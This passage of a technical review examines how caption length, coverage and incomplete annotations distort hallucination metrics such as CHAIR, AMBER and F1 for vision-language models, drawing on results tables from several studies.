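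The same can happen with hallucination. If a mitigation method makes captions shorter and each mention more reliable, both changes reduce the number of hallucinations, so adjusting for length makes the method look less effective than it is in use. If a method makes mentions more reliable but captions longer, as LLaVA-RLHF did, adjusting makes it look more effective than it is in use. Someone choosing a model to write captions usually cares about the total effect, while the direct effect is more useful for finding out whether a model has become better at recognising objects.

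*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* acknowledges this and calls the adjusted gap "a controlled counterfactual, not a deployment number". Dubois and colleagues likewise note that their method assumes the reader wants a comparison at equal length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length also affects human preferences, because longer answers tend to contain more information. They had GPT-4 write concise answers, detailed answers, and answers meant to be both detailed and high-quality. Human raters then compared these with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and with references of similar length.

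| GPT-4 answers | Human win rate, usual references (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Human win rate, references of similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, high quality | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues point to large differences between the length-controlled scores and the human win rates with the usual references. But those human ratings compare answers of unequal length, whereas the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of length. The ratings with references of similar length are a fairer test, and the adjusted scores are closer to them for all three kinds of answer. Still, the remaining error of 9.5 points for the high-quality answers suggests that the regression removes some of the effect of quality along with that of length.

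A single adjusted figure can also hide differences that depend on length. The DatologyAI regression uses the same length curve for both models in a pair, so it can't show one overtaking the other in longer responses. LeHaCE can show such reversals because it fits a separate line for each model.

In their chest radiograph study, Wang and Li applied logistic regression to hallucination itself, but they used it to predict errors rather than compare models. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.843, and adding other variables, including question type, raised it only to 0.858. They conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk. However, length partly reflects question type in their data, so the small improvement doesn't show that question type is unimportant. A similar regression could compare captioning models if it included terms for each model and each image.

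### Two caption benchmarks with opposite results

The DatologyAI study also compares its models with Qwen3.5 on two caption benchmarks. CAPability tests whether a caption mentions a particular item known to be in the image, so it measures coverage. For DetailCaps, the study reports the share of captions with a precision of at least 70%. Neither comparison adjusts for length.

| Benchmark | Model size | Curated (%) | Baseline (%) | Qwen3.5 (%) |
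|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPability | 2B | 67.2 | 66.9 | 80.3 |
| CAPability | 4B | 73.8 | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| DetailCaps | 2B | 90.1 | 85.2 | 79.9 |
| DetailCaps | 4B | 96.4 | 87.4 | 93.2 |

Qwen3.5 beats the curated model on CAPability at both sizes but loses to it on DetailCaps. Averaging the two benchmarks almost completely hides this difference, leaving Qwen3.5 ahead by less than 2 points at each size. The researchers attribute the opposite results to longer captions having more chances both to name the right object and to make an unsupported claim.

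Extra text doesn't always improve coverage, though. On DetailCaps, the 2B baseline's captions were about two and a half times as long as the curated model's, yet the two models had almost the same CAPability score.

The DetailCaps result at 4B also depends on how precision is summarised. Qwen3.5-4B had the highest average precision of all 14 models, at 87.9%, and falls behind the curated 4B model only in the share of captions that reach the cut-off. The researchers found the overall pattern stable for cut-offs between 60% and 80%, but the averages suggest that Qwen3.5-4B wrote more captions with low precision, not that its claims were generally less reliable.

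## Reporting coverage beside hallucination

Truncation, length bands and regression all hold the amount of text equal. Some researchers argue instead that captions should be compared when they convey the same amount of information about the image, regardless of length. If one model names eight objects in 40 words and another uses 80 words to name the same eight, a 40-word limit removes half of the second model's caption. These researchers report coverage beside hallucination, and a few have tried to hold coverage or the number of objects equal.

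### CCEval

*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCEval, an early test of this kind. The model being tested describes 100 images from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed object annotations. GPT-4 lists the objects in each caption and matches them with the annotated ones. Objects without a match count as hallucinated. Besides CHAIR and coverage, CCEval reports the average number of words and objects per caption, so readers can see whether the captions are comparable.

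| Model | Ordinary CHAIR test: words | Objects | CHAIR_I | CCEval: words | Objects | CHAIR_I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 108.4 | 8.0 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 42.5 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 92.3 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 32.7 |
| Shikra-7B | 91.2 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 109.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-13B | 90.2 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 108.0 | 9.3 | 23.8 | 33.6 |

InstructBLIP looked almost free of hallucination in the ordinary test because its captions named less than one object on average. In CCEval, its error rate is close to the other models'. CCEval also uses different images and a different matching procedure, but those changes applied to LLaVA-13B too, whose captions were already long, and its CHAIR_I rose by only 5 points, compared with 21 for InstructBLIP.

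Zhai and colleagues describe the captions as meeting "consistent constraints", but acknowledge in their appendix that CCEval doesn't enforce them. The four models wrote similar amounts because they got the same prompt and had learned from similar synthetic descriptions. For other models, Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the prompt or setting minimum and maximum lengths.

Coverage can change how we interpret a result. When LLaVA-7B was trained on 2.4 million examples instead of 158,000, its captions grew from 110 words to 297 and CHAIR_S rose from 82% to 87%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that more data of uncertain quality may increase hallucination. But CHAIR_I fell from 25.3% to 23.3% and coverage rose from 33.6% to 47.5%, so the objects the model mentioned were slightly more likely to be in the image, and its captions were much more complete.

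The paper's headline result, a 44% reduction in hallucination, needs a similar check. It comes from a version of LLaVA that puts doubtful objects in brackets. The score doesn't count bracketed objects as errors but includes them in the total, which lowers CHAIR_I from 25.3% to 14.0%. The captions average 7.63 unbracketed objects, 17.1% of them false, and 1.66 bracketed ones, 63.9% of them false. The brackets are useful to a reader, but about 2.4 of the 9.3 objects in an average caption (25%) are false, roughly the same share as without brackets.

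### Coverage in AMBER

Later work has mostly reported coverage without trying to equalise it. The best-known example is *AMBER*, a benchmark of 1,004 images that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) annotated for 337 kinds of object, including background items such as carpets and floors. A program extracts the nouns from a description, drops any that are not on the benchmark's object list, and compares the rest with the image's annotations. AMBER's CHAIR score corresponds to CHAIR_I, its Hal score to CHAIR_S, and its Cover score to coverage. The paper defines CHAIR and Cover as averages over descriptions, so short and long descriptions count equally.

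| Model | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 30.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 23.6 | 49.4 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 23.6 | 57.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 65.3 | 63.0 |

CogVLM and Qwen-VL have almost the same scores on both hallucination metrics, but CogVLM's coverage is 8 points higher. GPT-4V has the highest coverage and the lowest error rate per object (CHAIR), but a worse Hal than either model. The benchmark's overall score again leaves out coverage, since it averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

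In the CAS study, Wu and colleagues used AMBER to compare their method with others, including PAI, which strengthens the model's attention to the image.

| Model | Method | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra | Unmodified | 10.8 | 48.5 | 51.4 |
| Shikra | PAI | 8.2 | 21.4 | 33.5 |
| Shikra | CAS | 7.6 | 34.2 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unmodified | 7.7 | 31.1 | 49.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | PAI | 4.4 | 23.2 | 50.5 |
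| LLaVA-1.5 | CAS | 4.4 | 17.2 | 46.7 |

On Shikra, PAI more than halved Hal, but coverage fell from 51.4% to 33.5%. The error rate per object fell by only about a quarter, so naming fewer objects probably accounts for much of the improvement in Hal. CAS has a higher Hal than PAI on Shikra, but a lower error rate per object and nearly full coverage. On LLaVA-1.5, the two methods have the same CHAIR, and CAS has the lower Hal but also the lower coverage.

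A method can reduce hallucination without reducing coverage. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) introduces AttnReal, which moves attention from earlier text to the image, and reports coverage equal to or better than the baselines' on most models. When Wu and colleagues tested AttnReal on four models, it lowered Hal by 4 to 5 points and slightly raised coverage on all of them.

### Precision gained and recall lost

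In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues argue that mitigation methods generally raise precision but lower recall. They scored captions from LLaVA-1.5 on five random samples of 500 MSCOCO images. Their own method, SPARC, strengthens only the image tokens whose share of attention has just risen.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
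| OPERA | 84.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| VCD | 83.2 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| Volcano | 87.6 | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| PAI | 90.6 | 72.4 | 80.5 |
| SPARC | 87.7 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

Only Volcano, which revises its own captions, and PAI raised precision while lowering recall. OPERA and VCD lowered both. Jung and colleagues suggest that PAI found fewer objects because it strengthened all image tokens alike, which kept the model's attention from moving much around the picture. People who compared 100 captions preferred SPARC's to the unmodified model's for both precision and recall.

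The size of the trade-off depends on the test. On LLaVA-1.5, PAI lowered F1 by 1.5 points in this study and left it unchanged at 75.2 in the CAS study. With a 128-token limit, it raised F1 from 70.6 to 75.9 in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026). It is therefore not safe to say in general that PAI reduces recall.

The ranking also depends on how much weight the score gives to hallucination and to coverage. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* reports a score derived from F_β instead of F1. With β at 0.2, as in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, PAI would move from second-worst to best on the same captions, scoring 89.8 against 87.4 for SPARC and 84.5 for the unmodified model.

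### F1 as a control

Jo and colleagues report F1 beside CHAIR to expose models that lower their CHAIR scores by leaving out real objects. Their method, ACG, compares the model's attention output with and without the image tokens and amplifies the difference. A single parameter sets the strength of the amplification, and their results at different strengths are a good test of what F1 can detect.

| Model | Strength | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
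|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.0 | 91.6 | 47.4 | 12.8 | 77.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.1 | 80.8 | 34.2 | 7.6 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.0 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 51.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 72.9 | 27.6 | 9.0 | 70.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.4 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 54.3 |

At a strength of 3.0, LLaVA-1.5's captions shrink to about a quarter of their usual length, which either F1 or average length would reveal. At 0.4, MiniGPT-4's captions are longer than at 0.1 and almost free of hallucinated objects, but F1 falls by 16 points because the captions name far fewer of the objects in the image. Average length would not reveal this problem.

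F1 is less informative when it stays level. In the first two rows it differs by only 0.2 points, while the captions differ by 11 in average length. If F1 uses the same precision as CHAIR_I (P = 1 − CHAIR_I), the recall follows from

R = F1 × P ÷ (2P − F1)

This gives a recall of about 70% at a strength of 1.0 and 67% at 2.1. Precision rose by 5 points over the same range, but F1 did not show these opposite changes.

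The same arithmetic limits comparisons at matched F1, because when two captioners have the same F1, the one with higher precision must have lower recall. Jo and colleagues used such a comparison to test one component of ACG, a correction that removes the part of the adjustment pointing in the same direction as the text-only output. With F1 at about 74, CHAIR_I was 4.8% with the correction and 8.8% without it. Estimated recall was 61% with the correction and 63% without, a small loss for a gain of 4 points in precision. Matching recall directly avoids the problem. Lee did this by making the original LLaVA-1.5 stop earlier.

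F1 comparisons also need a reliable baseline. Whether ACG improves F1, for example, depends on which of two baseline scores from the same paper is used. In the main comparison, ACG has an F1 of 74.4 and unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has 70.6. In a separate test of image noise, the unmodified model has an F1 of 77.6 on clean images, 3.2 points higher than ACG's. Some setting may have differed between the two tests.

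Lee and colleagues score factuality and coverage separately. GPT-4o splits a caption into simple statements and judges each against the image and a reference description. Factuality is the share of statements it judges true. To measure coverage, a model answers multiple-choice questions about the image using only the caption. Both scores account for colours, positions and relations as well as objects. Padding a caption with safe statements can raise its factuality score without changing its coverage score.

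In a check on human-written descriptions, the factuality score fell from 62.8 to 52.3 with invented objects and to 51.9 with false relations, but only to 60.9 with false attributes. CLIPScore changed by less than half a point in each case. The score of 62.8 for unaltered descriptions is surprisingly low and suggests that the judge rejects many true statements, so differences in factuality between captions are more informative than the scores themselves.

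### Repetition that lowers CHAIR_I

Extra text can also make a bad caption look accurate, because repeated correct mentions dilute the errors in CHAIR_I. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of red scissors. With PAI, LLaVA-1.5 repeatedly writes that the scissors are on a table and the handle is visible.

The example shows the breakdown clearly but illustrates its effect on the score poorly. Wu and colleagues identify a black handle as the error, but CHAIR counts neither handles nor colours, though it does count tables. If the image's object list has no table, each repeated sentence adds one correct mention and one false one, pushing CHAIR_I towards 50%. If the list does have a table, the score is zero however often the sentence recurs.

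The average repetition rates are better evidence. The rate is the share of six-word sequences in a caption that repeat an earlier one. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO:

| Method | Repetition rate (%) | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.17 | 57.6 | 17.8 | 75.2 |
| CAS | 0.08 | 35.8 | 12.2 | 76.0 |
| PAI | 2.72 | 37.4 | 10.1 | 75.2 |
| OPERA | 6.63 | 70.4 | 22.2 | 71.8 |

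PAI has a lower CHAIR_I than CAS but a higher CHAIR_S, and repetition can't improve CHAIR_S. A rough estimate suggests that repetition explains only a little of PAI's low CHAIR_I. If all of PAI's repetition came from captions that loop until the 512-token limit, about 14 of the 500 captions would be affected. At one correct mention per repeated sentence, those loops would add roughly 12% to the total number of mentions, and removing them would raise CHAIR_I from 10.1% to about 11%. That would still be lower than CAS's CHAIR_I and far lower than the unmodified model's. Repetition also doesn't reliably lower CHAIR_I, because a model can repeat false objects too. OPERA repeats even more than PAI and has the worst CHAIR_I of the four.

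Counting each kind of object once per caption would remove the effect. Coverage already works this way, since a second mention of the scissors doesn't increase it.

### Objects missing from the annotations

Measuring coverage and precision depends on an accurate list of what is in the image. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, inspected the objects that CHAIR marked as hallucinated in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 MSCOCO images. They judged more than 55% of these labels to be unjustified. Some came from crude word matching, such as finding a "bowl" in "toilet bowl", or a car in a sentence saying there were no cars. Others were for real objects that the reference captions left out, like a laptop's keyboard or a distant traffic light. If that share held generally, a CHAIR_I of 13% would correspond to a true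 error rate of about 6%.

The figure may be too high for standard CHAIR, which uses the annotators' labels as well as human captions. Those labels should include some of the objects that are missing from the human captions in the paper's examples. Feng and colleagues also argue that both problems get worse in detailed captions, but they give examples rather than rates at different lengths.

They found that LLaVA-1.5 mentions smaller objects as a caption goes on. Annotators are more likely to miss small objects, so missing annotations may explain some of the apparent rise in late errors. They can't explain all of it, because Zhou and colleagues found that errors also clustered late in descriptions that people had checked by hand.

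CCEval and AMBER treat real objects missing from the annotations differently, but neither counts them toward coverage. Suppose two captions name the same five annotated objects, and one also names four real objects that the annotators missed. CCEval gives both captions the same coverage but counts the four extra objects as hallucinations, so the more detailed caption has a CHAIR_I of 44% and the other has 0%. AMBER ignores any of the four whose names are not on its object list and counts the rest as errors. Captions with equal measured coverage can therefore contain different amounts of correct information, and the more real objects a caption names beyond the annotations, the more coverage understates that information.

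### Equal length against equal coverage

Even with perfect annotations, the two kinds of comparison can favour different models. Suppose a photograph contains ten objects. Model A describes it in a dense 50-word caption, and Model B writes a looser caption of 100 words.

| Caption | Real objects named | False objects named | CHAIR_I | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete (50 words) | 6 | 1 | 14% | 60% | 71% |
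| B, first 50 words | 3 | 0 | 0% | 30% | 46% |
| B, complete (100 words) | 6 | 2 | 25% | 60% | 67% |

B hallucinates less at 50 words, where it has no errors and A has one, but A hallucinates less at 60% coverage, where it has one error and B has two. Both results are correct. The first matters to someone who will read only 50 words and cares most about avoiding false statements, and the second to someone who needs to know what is in the picture.

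Researchers can avoid choosing a single point of comparison by cutting the captions at many lengths and plotting false objects against real ones. Wang and colleagues truncated descriptions at several lengths and found that Cover and Hal rose together, but they plotted each score against length. Plotting the two scores against each other would show which model makes fewer errors at any given level of coverage.
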